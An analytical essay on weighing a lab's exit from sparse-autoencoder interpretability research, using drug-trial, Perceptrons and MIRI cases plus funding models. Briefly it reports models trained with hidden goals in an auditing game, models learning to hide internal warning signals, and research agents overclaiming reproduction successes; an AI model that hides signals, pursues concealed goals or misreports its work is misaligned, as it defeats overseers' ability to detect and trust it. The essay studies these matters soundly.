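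The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the researchers built these models to be easy to understand. Gao concedes that this makes the two results hard to compare, and guesses that the approach could extend to existing models. He doesn't expect it to scale directly to the largest ones, but thinks researchers might find patterns in small models that also occur in large ones.

One commenter replied that the goal was unclear. The commenter argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal was only to give more reliable answers than other methods, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious. But the commenter liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, so the dispute was more about how to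 justify the work than about whether to fund it.

Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a weakness in pragmatic methods. If developers train a model against a warning signal they found inside it, the model may learn to hide the signal. Understanding what causes the problem behind the signal might let them fix it without teaching the model to hide it.

Gao's position is also evidence against copying. He knew SAEs well, having been first author of an earlier paper on scaling them up, and his new work took a different direction from DeepMind's. Sharkey's group took a third. If they had been copying DeepMind, they would probably have adopted its new agenda too. Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's post, so the disagreement was hardly a secret or a falling-out.

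Most of the known dissenters, however, are established researchers. Marks and Gao work at leading laboratories, and Christopher Potts is a professor at Stanford. A doctoral student who still believed in SAEs would take a bigger risk by saying so, and there is little public record of what such students did.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, worries about senior people's influence over others' choices. Neural networks and computer text generation both once seemed unfashionable dead ends, so he is reluctant to steer anyone away from a whole area and prefers to assess individual claims. He still grants the critics' strongest point, which is that interpretability played no publicly known part in catching or fixing the problem when a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025. People noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed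 it by changing the model's training and instructions. In August 2025, Potts felt he still had no success story in safety to point to.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger called yogesh objects to the new programme from the other side, arguing that a method may teach people how a model works without improving any measure of safety, or the reverse. If researchers must beat simple baselines to continue, projects that were teaching them something will stop. They will also tend to improve the measure more slowly than people who use whatever works, because looking inside a model takes extra effort. The risk is real, though DeepMind's two-week exploration periods and its support for some curiosity-driven research leave room for the projects yogesh wants to protect.

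### Later results on known concepts

Results since March 2025 mostly support DeepMind's view that simpler methods work better when people know what they are looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that tests methods for controlling the language a model writes in. One simple method computes the difference between two average activations and pushes the model in that direction. On a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer, it scored 84.5 when applied to the model's ordinary activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two versions worked on different layers of the model, so SAEs may not be responsible for the whole gap.

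Some researchers reported good results for SAEs in text classification, but they compared SAEs with a baseline that read only the activations at the last word or word fragment. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline combine information from the whole text, much as the SAE probes did, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of baseline can't explain all of the disagreement between the studies, which also differed in other ways.

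Results on unlearning are now more favourable to SAEs than they were. Farrell and colleagues found that suppressing several SAE latents at once did too much damage. Later systems first check whether an input concerns the forbidden topic and intervene only if it does, which can avoid needless damage. This answers part of the earlier objection, but the improvement might come from the check rather than the SAE. A fair comparison would add the same check to a method without SAEs.

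Single successes are also unreliable. In one 2026 study of how a small Gemma model judges sentiment, an SAE-based method improved the score by 37 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3 points with another. Someone who had tried only the first wording would have reported a large improvement. An unlucky choice of test setup could equally make SAEs look useless, so DeepMind's negative results call for the same caution.

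Lamsiyah and colleagues give advice much like DeepMind's. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect something known, and trying simple directions in the activations before using an SAE to control a model's output. They find SAEs more compelling for making discoveries or reusing one set of concepts across many questions. The survey comes from a university group with no stake in DeepMind's decision, though it relies partly on the same experiments.

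### Later results on discovery and oversight

Evidence that SAEs help with discovery weakens the blanket claim that they don't work more than it weakens DeepMind's judgement, because the DeepMind team had also said that SAEs help with discovery. Whether they are better at it than the alternatives is an open question. In the discussion of the March post, a team member wrote that this was still unclear, since some alternatives don't need access to a model's internals and others avoid the large initial cost of training SAEs.

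In an auditing game at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and auditors tried to work out what it was. SAEs initially seemed to be among the best tools for this. But Marks, who helped run the game, said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, turned out to be a good alternative for examining the training data. He took this mostly as a sign that interpretability in general is less necessary than he had thought. Nanda said the game had partly inspired his interest in testing interpretability on debugging tasks, so the two labs influenced each other.

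Marks estimated that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He attributed most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For example, a model might report what it believes, or what it thinks a person believes. If the person is right about everything in the training data, both approaches give the same answers, so an ordinary probe can't learn the difference from those labelled examples. Someone who could read the model's concepts might be able to pick out the right one.

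DeepMind's probing experiment had labelled data, so it didn't test this use. A sceptic asked Marks whether the problem would arise in practice, since people willing to put great effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. Nobody has settled this question. If Marks is right, DeepMind's evidence leaves much of what SAEs might be good for untested.

Newer tools also compete with SAEs for discovery. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, training Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. A researcher can then read a description of what the model may be thinking, without inspecting thousands of latents. But as yogesh points out, Anthropic warns that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the translator could describe things the activation doesn't contain. For instance, the translator might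 infer that the model is being tested and wrongly report that the model suspects this.

SAE labels can also be wrong, but each latent is a fixed calculation, so researchers can check its label by seeing exactly when the latent is active on new texts. An auditor could use the translator to suggest what to look for, then confirm it with a probe or an SAE latent.

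## What became of work that leaders turned away from

It is too early to tell whether the researchers who stopped working on SAEs in 2025 were right. Drug development offers older cases and better records. Companies have announced the end of thousands of drug projects. The disease and date are known for each project, and the biological target usually is too, so economists can see what rivals did next and sometimes how it turned out.

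### How drug companies respond to a rival's failure

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied about 10,640 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about 16% of the projects that reach it are later approved in the US.

When a rival's drug for the same disease fails, a company has one competitor fewer, which is a reason to continue its own project. But if both drugs acted on the same *target*, meaning the same molecule in the body, the failure is evidence that this way of treating the disease doesn't work. Krieger sorted rivals by disease and target, and measured how often companies dropped their own projects in the six months after each kind of failure. He compared these projects with others of the same age, for the same disease, where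 there had been no recent news of a rival's failure.

| The failed rival's drug | Projects that ever saw such a failure | Change in the rate of dropping projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same disease, same target | About 10% | +109% |
| Different disease, same target | 43% | +17% |
| Same disease, different target | 95% | No clear change |

The 109% increase is from a low starting rate, since companies dropped an average of 1.2% of projects each quarter. At twice that rate, they would drop about 5% of projects in six months instead of 2.4%, so most companies carried on after hearing that their closest rival had failed.

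Some drug companies did react at once. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug for the same target and said Incyte's failure was part of the reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another such drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Two companies might also stop at about the same time without learning from each other, because each company's own trial shows that the target is no good. Krieger checked for this by looking only at young projects, including a group in their first six quarters of phase II. The median phase II trial lasts ten quarters, so few of these companies would have had final results, but they responded to rivals' failures about as strongly as the rest. Leaving out projects near the end of their trials also made little difference, and companies didn't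 start dropping projects in the months before a rival's announcement. These checks can't exclude every common cause, since independent monitors sometimes see bad results early and stop a trial, but they make it unlikely that coincidence explains most of the effect.

The companies also seem to have responded selectively to rivals' failures. Those with projects already in phase III, which had better evidence of their own, ignored rivals' failures in phase II. Failures that came with a press release had no more influence than those without one. After a failure on the same target in a different disease, companies with few other rivals on that target became about 85% more likely to drop their projects, while those with many became at most 16% more likely to do so, perhaps because they expected more results soon.

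Krieger estimated that without this learning, companies would have dropped 129 fewer projects, about 5% of the total. He also estimated that it redirected more than $2 billion in research money. But he noted that his estimates "cannot reveal whether additional terminations are wise choices".

### Whether the followers were right

The closest evidence comes from a change in US law that, from 2007, required companies to publish the detailed designs and results of their clinical trials, including failed ones. Before then, rivals often knew only that a project had started or stopped. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this change to study what companies did with the extra information.

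University researchers had already been disclosing many of their trials, because from 2004 leading medical journals required it of anyone who wanted to publish. The new law should therefore have mattered most for diseases studied mainly by companies. Hsu and colleagues found that project suspensions did rise more for those diseases, and that companies started fewer new projects on them.

Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project when others working on the same disease had suspended theirs. Afterwards, it was more likely to, especially when the others had published details of failed trials. Taken at face value, this means that companies followed rivals out when they knew the reasons for the exit, but not otherwise. That would count against the theory of research races, in which firms infer bad news from the exit alone. However, Hsu and colleagues grouped rivals by disease,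 not by target. Krieger's results suggest that most of those exits would have revealed little technical information, so the comparison may understate how much companies learned from the few that did.

Some consequences were good. Drugs whose trials began after the law had about 49% fewer reports of serious harm, or 89 fewer a year for the average drug. Companies' investment also tracked stock market investors' view of their prospects more closely than before.

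But the number of active projects, which had been growing by about 25% a year, almost stopped growing. Hsu and colleagues tried to estimate how this affected patients, using the 20 diseases that cause the most lost years of healthy life. Between 2000 and 2016, the burden of disease fell by 8.3% for the diseases where project growth had slowed least, and rose by 4.2% for those where it had slowed most. If the slowdown caused the difference, patients lost 7.6 million healthy years because of it. When the researchers grouped the same diseases by how much drug safety had improved, they found a possible gain of 10.2 million healthy years.

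Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable net benefit, because both rest on two years of data for 20 diseases, and much besides new drugs affected people's health over that period. Hsu and colleagues left the overall effect to future research. Their results suggest that companies got better at avoiding bad projects but may also have given up some good ones.

The evidence about following rivals into an area is clearer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023) summarises a study by Panos Markou, Stelios Kavadias and Nektarios Oraiopoulos of 9,041 projects at the 15 largest drug companies. When a rival had a drug for the same disease in early trials, a company became more likely to start its own trials, but its drug was no more likely to win approval. Its chances improved only if the rival had successfully completed phase II. Companies were therefore acting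 on a rival's decision to invest, although only the rival's results helped predict approval. An AI laboratory that has just hired a team for a new agenda is like a drug company in phase I, so its decision should persuade few others to follow.

Even a failed trial may not settle whether a drug target is worthless. *Analysis of in vitro bioactivity data extracted from drug discovery literature*, a 2011 ranking of drug targets, was going to cite the cholesterol-related protein CETP as a failed target because Pfizer had halted its drug torcetrapib. While the paper was in draft, Merck's anacetrapib, a drug for the same protein, did better in phase III. Merck eventually decided not to seek approval for it. Someone asking whether companies had been right to give up on CETP could have got a different answer in each of three decades.

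### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns by adjusting numerical weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. Research on neural networks shrank and did not fully recover until the late 1980s. Today's language models are neural networks, so people often cite the episode as a warning against following leaders.

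A small case shows the kind of limit Minsky and Papert proved. Suppose a perceptron has to report whether an odd number of lights is on, and there are only two lights. It adds a weight a if the first is on and b if the second is on, and answers "odd" if the total is above a threshold t. To be right every time, it needs

- 0 ≤ t, because no lights is not odd
- a > t and b > t, because one light is odd
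- a + b ≤ t, because two lights is not odd

The middle line implies that a + b is more than 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b is more than t, which contradicts the last line. So no choice of weights works. Rosenblatt's machines also had detectors that each examined part of a picture before the weights were applied, but Minsky and Papert showed that adding detectors didn't remove the limits on what the machines could compute. Such a machine can tell whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd only if at least one of its detectors looks at every point.

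None of this applies to a network with another layer that can learn. With two lights, one unit can detect whether at least one light is on and another whether both are, and subtracting the second from the first gives the right answer. Researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere, but they presented this as a judgement, not a theorem. The conclusion that neural networks in general were a dead end went well beyond what they had proved.

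Not all of the departures were a response to the book, either. Olazaran's *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) discusses separately how the work ended for Rosenblatt, for Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, and for a group at the research institute SRI. Widrow's group had largely turned to adaptive filters for signal processing by the mid-1960s, after failing to find a way to train networks with several layers. Rosenblatt died in 1971.

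In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official version of events, in which Minsky and Papert showed that progress in neural networks was impossible, came out of the rise of symbolic AI. This rival approach programs computers with explicit symbols and rules, and by then it had its own funding and authorities. Neural network researchers had interpreted Minsky and Papert's results in several different ways.

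Funders had also favoured the rival approach, symbolic AI. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online history, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research on how little his office gave Rosenblatt compared with what ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave symbolic AI. Some of that gap probably predates the book, and if so, the proofs can't have caused that part. The evidence is thin, though, and doesn't show how any particular funder reacted in 1969.

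Researchers overcame the training problem by replacing units that are either on or off with units whose output rises smoothly. A small change in any weight then makes a small change in the error, so researchers can use calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight, however many layers there are. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method, *backpropagation*, famous in 1986. Paul Werbos had described a version of it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, when few people were still interested.

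Olazaran points out that after the revival, people rewrote the official history, claiming that Minsky and Papert had held back a promising field. Papert (1988) complained that the standard story gave him a part in something like a fairy tale, though he admitted he was not a neutral observer.

Leaving in 1970 may have been a reasonable choice for some researchers. A doctoral student who stayed would have waited some 16 years for the method that revived the field, using computers far too slow for most of what neural networks now do. The stronger criticism is of the field as a whole. One researcher can sensibly leave a problem that a dozen others are still working on, but hardly anyone was still looking for a way to train the extra layer.

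### MIRI's two changes of direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit and one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment, began a new research programme in 2017. MIRI wanted to find a foundation for building AI that people could align, without relying on the kind of training that produces today's neural networks. It kept most of the work private.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If these explanations were equally likely, there would be only a one-in-three chance that the theory was at fault.

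Soares also said that the work was going too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. That is a reason to drop the work only for people who share his timeline. If the programme needed another 20 years, a group that expected advanced AI within 10 should drop it, but a funder who expected it in 40 could accept everything Soares said about the research and still want to pay for it.

Some of the staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved on to different experiments. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. MIRI's public theoretical work also continued in 2020. Scott Garrabrant was developing *Cartesian frames*, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the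 hypotheses being considered.

MIRI was not recommending other people's work either. Its leaders were still pessimistic about most other proposals and expected their own next projects to differ from what was popular elsewhere.

The second change was broader. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that the release of ChatGPT had made more people willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as the institute's new top priority, and described growing hope for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling extinction "extremely likely" without a government effort of that kind. It still supported some alignment research, "though much less than before", one of its communications staff wrote that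 year in the discussion of a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to a wider public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI changed course because it judged that the whole field was moving too slowly compared with AI, and because it saw a new political opportunity. That is hardly evidence against any particular method. A researcher could think both that MIRI was right to change course and that infra-Bayesianism was the best technical work available.

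As of October 2026, outsiders can't tell whether MIRI was right to drop its 2017 programme. They never saw most of the work, so they couldn't take over the project either. DeepMind's decision on SAEs will be easier to judge, because anyone can download the tools and continue the work.

### Why famous cases mislead

*Perceptrons* is famous because neural networks came back. If they had stayed useless, few people outside the history of computing would have heard of Rosenblatt. Other agendas that researchers dropped in 1970 and never revived have no such story, even though the decisions to drop them may have been just as contested at the time.

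Let w be the share of all exits that were mistakes, m the chance that people remember a mistaken exit, and d the chance that they remember a correct one. The share of remembered exits that were mistakes is then

wm / (wm + (1 − w)d)

If 5% of exits are mistakes, and people remember 80% of those but only 2% of the rest, then 68% of the exits people remember are mistakes (0.04/0.059). Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that leaders were usually wrong to leave, even though they were right 95% of the time.

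Counting every abandoned agenda would fix this problem, but if everyone leaves an agenda, nobody produces the result that would show whether they should have stayed. A list of dead ends from 1980 might well have included neural networks.

Suppose researchers have abandoned 200 agendas. Someone later returns to 20 of them, and 8 turn out to work. The other 180 might all be worthless or all be good, so the share of good agendas among the 200 could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. People probably return to the most promising ones first, so the share is unlikely to exceed the 40% success rate among the 20. But even with a range of 4% to 40%, leaders could have been wrong to abandon almost none of the agendas or nearly half of them.

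The reason for abandoning a project also matters. Conter and Ion (2025) argue that small drug companies, which rely on outside investors, may abandon valuable projects because they run out of money. If such a project later succeeds elsewhere, that success doesn't show that the company misjudged the science.

An abandoned project can also be useful without being revived, if later work builds on what it found. SAEs could prove worthwhile even if nobody uses them in ten years, as long as they lead to something better.

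A fair sample would have to start from a list of research agendas made before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would cover the agendas leaders kept as well as those they dropped, record why they dropped each one, and use a definition of success fixed in advance. *Learning When to Quit*, by Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, used something close to this for internet standards. The organisation that maintains those standards keeps the proposals submitted to it, so the data included abandoned proposals as well as successful ones.

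The sample would also have to be large. If 10% of the agendas that leaders dropped were good, compared with 20% of those they kept, detecting the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 200 agendas in each group. AI safety is too young a field to have 400 agendas with known outcomes.

Drug development has many abandoned projects to study, but a company that stops a trial never finds out what the trial would have shown. The only complete remedy is to continue some of the abandoned work, chosen at random so that the most promising cases don't dominate. Even a small random sample would be informative. If researchers picked 20 abandoned agendas at random, tested each properly, and found that none worked, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 14% of all abandoned agendas were good.

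## How a funder or researcher can weigh a redirection

When a leading lab leaves a research agenda, a grantmaker has to act before anyone knows whether the lab was right. She needs to judge how likely the agenda is to be good and how much one more grant would add to it. The lab's exit usually makes the agenda look less likely to be good. But if many researchers follow the lab out, another grant can add more, because fewer people are working on the agenda's best open problems.

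### When an exit makes an agenda more attractive

Let q be the chance that an agenda is good and n the number of people working on it. Assume that the value of a good agenda grows with the logarithm of n, so that going from 50 people to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. One more person then adds about 1/n if the agenda is good and nothing if it is poor, so the expected value of adding someone is

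q / n

Take an invented agenda with 100 people and a 40% chance of being good. A leader leaves, and q falls to 25%.

| | q | n | Value of one more person | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the exit | 0.40 | 100 | 0.0040 | |
| Ten people leave | 0.25 | 90 | 0.0028 | −31% |
| Break-even | 0.25 | 62.5 | 0.0040 | None |
| Sixty people leave | 0.25 | 40 | 0.0063 | +56% |

Here q falls by 37.5%, so the value of one more person stays the same if n also falls by 37.5%. If a smaller share of people leave, newcomers should be more reluctant to join than before, and if a larger share leave, they should be more willing, even though they now think worse of the agenda.

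It matters why the sixty left. If they copied the leader, q stays at 25%. If each had run separate experiments with disappointing results, q would be much lower. With 40 people remaining, one more person is worth less than before the exit if q is below 16%. So the exit makes an additional person more valuable if the sixty were copying, but may not if they were well informed.

The people who leave also crowd the agenda they join. Suppose all sixty join the leader's new agenda, which had 50 people and has a 50% chance of being good. Before the move, one more person there was worth 0.5/50, or 0.010, which is 2.5 times as much as on the old agenda. Afterwards, one more person is worth 0.5/110, or about 0.0045, and the old agenda is the better place to go. The reasons that may justify following early therefore no longer justify it a year later.

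These results depend on assuming logarithmic returns. If crowding matters less, so that one more person adds q/√n, that person still adds about 1% less after sixty departures than before the exit.

A small agenda may also stop working altogether if it has too few people. If this one needs 50 people to maintain its tools and check its results, a 41st person adds nothing unless nine more join too. Newcomers might also achieve less than before if the leader withdrew software and trained models that everyone relied on. A loss of more than 36% would cancel the gain from sixty people leaving. DeepMind did the opposite with SAEs by releasing Gemma Scope 2.

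### A procedure, tried on the March 2025 announcement

A funder or researcher can put these pieces together in six steps.

1. Write down q before reading the announcement.
2. Identify exactly what the laboratory dropped, and check that the decision at hand concerns the same thing.
3. Read the experiments and adjust q for them.
4. Estimate what the laboratory knows but hasn't published, and adjust q again for that alone.
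5. Count other people's departures only as far as they had reasons of their own.
6. Estimate how many people remain, and work out the value of one more.

Someone who skips the first step can't tell afterwards how much of their opinion came from the lab. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, recommends also telling other people this earlier figure, so they can combine independent opinions instead of several copies of one. A funder who has already read the announcement could look up what they wrote about the agenda in an old grant report, or ask a colleague who hasn't read the announcement.

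A hypothetical grantmaker in March 2025 is reviewing a proposal for a year's work on improving SAEs. Before reading DeepMind's post, she estimates a 40% chance that such work would be worth the effort. She has tried to allow for unreported failures. A month earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues had remarked on how few negative results there were about SAEs on downstream tasks.

She then checks what DeepMind dropped. The team had stopped trying to improve SAEs, and her applicant wants to improve them, so the announcement is relevant. If the applicant had wanted to use existing SAEs to look for unexpected behaviour in a model, the announcement would barely have changed her estimate, and she could have stopped here.

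Next she reads the post and the three other projects it relies on. She judges each of the four negative results to be 1.3 times as likely if the agenda is poor as if it is good. She doesn't use a higher ratio because the experiments tested the SAEs of early 2025, and her applicant hopes to build better ones. If the four results were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.3⁴, or 2.9. But the projects share several authors, so she assumes a correlation of 0.3 and counts the results as about 2.1 independent ones, which gives a ratio of 1.7. Her estimate of the probability that the agenda is good falls from 40% to 28%.

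She might also lower her opinion of earlier successes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe repeatedly being misled by promising SAE results that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win", so a bias against SAEs is unlikely to explain their findings.

The grantmaker applies a further ratio of 1.15 for what DeepMind's team had learned about SAEs but not published, which brings q to 25%. If a colleague then tells her that SAEs don't work and can cite only DeepMind's post, she doesn't change q. Sharkey's group had its own theoretical reasons for leaving, so she would count its departure separately if she hadn't already accounted for it.

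The last step is the hardest because nobody has counted the people trying to improve SAEs. The available counts of papers show no collapse, and n would have to fall by 37.5% to make up for the fall in q. If n hasn't changed, one more project is worth 37.5% less than before, so she should fund a proposal to improve SAEs only if it is at least 1.6 times as promising as the weakest one she would have accepted before the announcement. A project on why SAEs lose information that matters on unfamiliar prompts might qualify, but a project offering another small gain in reconstruction accuracy probably wouldn't.

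Her numbers are guesses. If she had used 1.2 instead of 1.3, she would have finished at 28%, and if she had used 1.5, at 20%. The procedure is still useful because it prevents some large mistakes. If she had treated the four results as independent, and then halved her odds again for the departure itself, she would have reached 10%.

DeepMind's suggestion that the field had over-invested in SAEs is partly a judgement about how many people were working on them, and it goes out of date as people leave the area. A funder who repeats it two years later should check whether it is still true.

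### How much to defer

The grantmaker's calculation might take an afternoon, so she could reasonably ask why she should trust it over the judgement of a team that spent more than a year on the subject.

The main argument for deferring more is lack of time and access. Tsvi's post *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) points out that a person can become an expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions they care about. A funder weighing forty agendas can't investigate them all. Tsvi's later post, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, adds that investigating something independently takes a lot of work, and that deferring is respectable as long as one admits it.

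People who disagree with experts are also often wrong. Suppose a laboratory judges agendas correctly 80% of the time, and an outsider who has read one blog post does so 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, an outsider who always backs their own view will be wrong in 73% of their disagreements with the laboratory.

The argument for deferring less is that people often respond to a leader's standing rather than their evidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* cites "Death with Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky wrote that everyone is virtually certain to die soon. The critic thought the post had a large effect on the community even though it contained no substantial arguments, and couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much influence. Deferring to DeepMind's March post is easier to justify because readers could examine its experiments.

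Tsvi recalls that in 2016, when people asked why he worked on decision theory, he would explain how it might help researchers understand what kinds of AI agent are possible. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics. He thinks many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and that as a result the field put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI (AI with general, human-level abilities). He suggests that people say when they are deferring, so that others can respond to what Yudkowsky thinks instead of to what everyone seems to think.

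Wei Dai, another participant in the forum, objected in the comments that people shouldn't have deferred at all in this case. He said he had considered several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements obvious mistakes at the time, including the idea that a small team could win the race to AI and also make it safe. He argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. Tsvi replied that each question would take at least a career. He also said he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, and had chosen Yudkowsky as his example because he considered Yudkowsky the best strategist in the field and deferring to him had still turned out badly.

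The two agree that people had deferred too much, but they disagree about whether admitting it would have been enough. On that question, Wei Dai has the stronger case. If a hundred researchers say they work on decision theory because Yudkowsky does, nobody will mistake them for a hundred independent opinions. But all hundred are still working on decision theory, and nobody is doing the work they neglected.

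A funder can avoid this by deferring to the leader about q without copying its choice of work. The grantmaker could accept DeepMind's opinion of SAEs completely and still fund an SAE project if enough other people had stopped working on them. She would disagree with DeepMind about where the next grant does the most good, which she may know more about than DeepMind does.

It also helps to decide in advance what would end the deference. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests that people who can't judge the technical question should still be able to name evidence that would make them trust the expert less, such as a visible error that matters to the expert's case. For the March post, that might be a demonstration that the dense probe relied on a clue in the prompts' formatting.

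### Who is deciding

A large funder can't treat n as fixed, because its own decisions change it. Suppose it pays for 60 of the 100 people on the invented agenda. If it stops funding all 60 after the leader leaves, one more person becomes worth 56% more than before. It should instead cut until about 62 people remain, if its other options are worth the same as before. Other donors also follow large funders, so a large funder that cuts funding should say whether it evaluated the agenda itself or relied on the laboratory.

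A small funder changes n very little and can look for gaps that others have left. It might wait a few months to see how many people follow the leader out, then support one or two good projects among those that remain. But other small funders may have the same idea. If ten of them each see that only 40 people are left, and each pays for ten more people, the agenda has 140 people, and one more person is worth less than half as much as before the leader left. The funders can prevent this by telling one another their plans. They may also need to pool their money if the agenda has a minimum size.

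A junior researcher has to weigh more than the field's marginal value. A doctoral student a year into a thesis on improving SAEs also needs a supervisor who can help, maintained tools, and a job afterwards. The pivot penalty is a weaker reason to stay for a student than for an established researcher. A sensible compromise is to choose a next experiment that is useful whatever the result, such as a careful comparison of SAEs with linear probes, which would teach the student both methods. If a funder wants students to stay on an unfashionable agenda for the good of the field, it should pay them for the risk, perhaps by guaranteeing support until the end of the thesis.

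A rival laboratory has the least reason to defer to DeepMind, because it can run the experiment itself. It can also test SAEs on models DeepMind has never seen, so its errors should be less correlated with DeepMind's than a university group's would be if that group used Gemma. If it employs ten people on SAEs, a month of work by two of them takes less than 2% of the team's annual time. The laboratory should also check whether it had the same hopes as DeepMind. If, like Marks, it never expected SAEs to give a complete breakdown, it has less reason to change course. Outsiders will count its decision as a second opinion, so it should say how much of that decision rested on its own results.

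### What funders can do

Funders can make all of these decisions easier by paying for evidence. One way is to divide a grant into stages. Suppose a project on the invented agenda costs $1 million and would be worth $3 million if the agenda is good. With q at 25%, the expected result of paying for everything at once is

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

or a loss of $250,000. Now suppose the funder first spends $200,000 of the million on a test that 80% of good agendas and 20% of poor ones pass, and pays the remaining $800,000 only after a pass. The expected result is

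−0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 × (3 − 0.8) − 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

or a gain of $120,000. Splitting the grant makes the project worth starting.

The calculation depends on how many good agendas pass the test. If only half do, the expected result is a loss of $45,000. Some research takes years to produce results, and no six-month test in 1970 would have shown that neural networks deserved more money. Short stages also make it harder to recruit people who would have to leave a secure job.

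A funder can also reserve a minority of its money for agendas that leading labs have left. If it reserves ten of its 100 places, and each is worth 60% as much as an ordinary place, the reserve lowers the expected value of its funding by 4%. In return, the agendas keep some researchers who might notice if the labs were wrong to leave. Two teams of five would usually be better than ten people working alone on ten agendas, because teammates can check one another's work. The main risk is that the money goes to people who will never give up on their agenda. The funder can reduce this risk by choosing some of the agendas at random and setting a date to review each one.

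Replication is cheaper, but it may still cost more than it is worth to any single funder or researcher. Suppose a careful replication of DeepMind's probing experiment costs $20,000, and thirty funders and researchers would each gain $2,000 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $60,000, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. *Tools for deferring gracefully* makes the same point, that a group often benefits when one member investigates something no member should investigate just for their own sake. A funder with many grantees in a field is the natural candidate to pay.

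Finally, a funder can ask the laboratory which unpublished results influenced the decision, whether the team would have left if it had had more staff, and what would bring it back. The laboratory may refuse to answer some of this, but asking takes only a few emails. For example, a funder could ask Smith and colleagues to put a number on the "significant progress" that might bring them back to SAE research. They might agree to look again if probes on an SAE's reconstruction lost less than 0.01 on unfamiliar prompts in several tasks, compared with 0.048 in the harmful-intent experiment. A staged grant could use the same figure as its test.

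### Whether research agents make checking cheaper

AI agents can now do much of the work of repeating a machine learning experiment, which could make replication a routine response to a redirection. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce the central result of each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The researchers chose the experiment that supported each paper's main claim with the fewest resources, and a separate AI model checked the logs instead of relying on the agents' reports.

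| What the paper's authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
| --- | --- |
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

The attempts cost about $12 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. These figures cover computing and running the agents, but not paying the people who prepared the tasks and audited the papers.

A funder could easily misread the results, because a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones. A success is then about 8 times as likely if the result is sound (41/5), but a failure is only 1.6 times as likely if it is unsound (95/59). Where there is no code and the agent reproduces only 15% of sound results, the ratio for a failure falls to 1.1. People do better, though on different papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running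 effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

Agents' own verdicts are unreliable too. They claimed 128 successes, but the checker confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10, while the strongest claimed 19 and had 27. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number, and Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent, chance or the paper was responsible. They also left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of the cost, so the best systems may do better.

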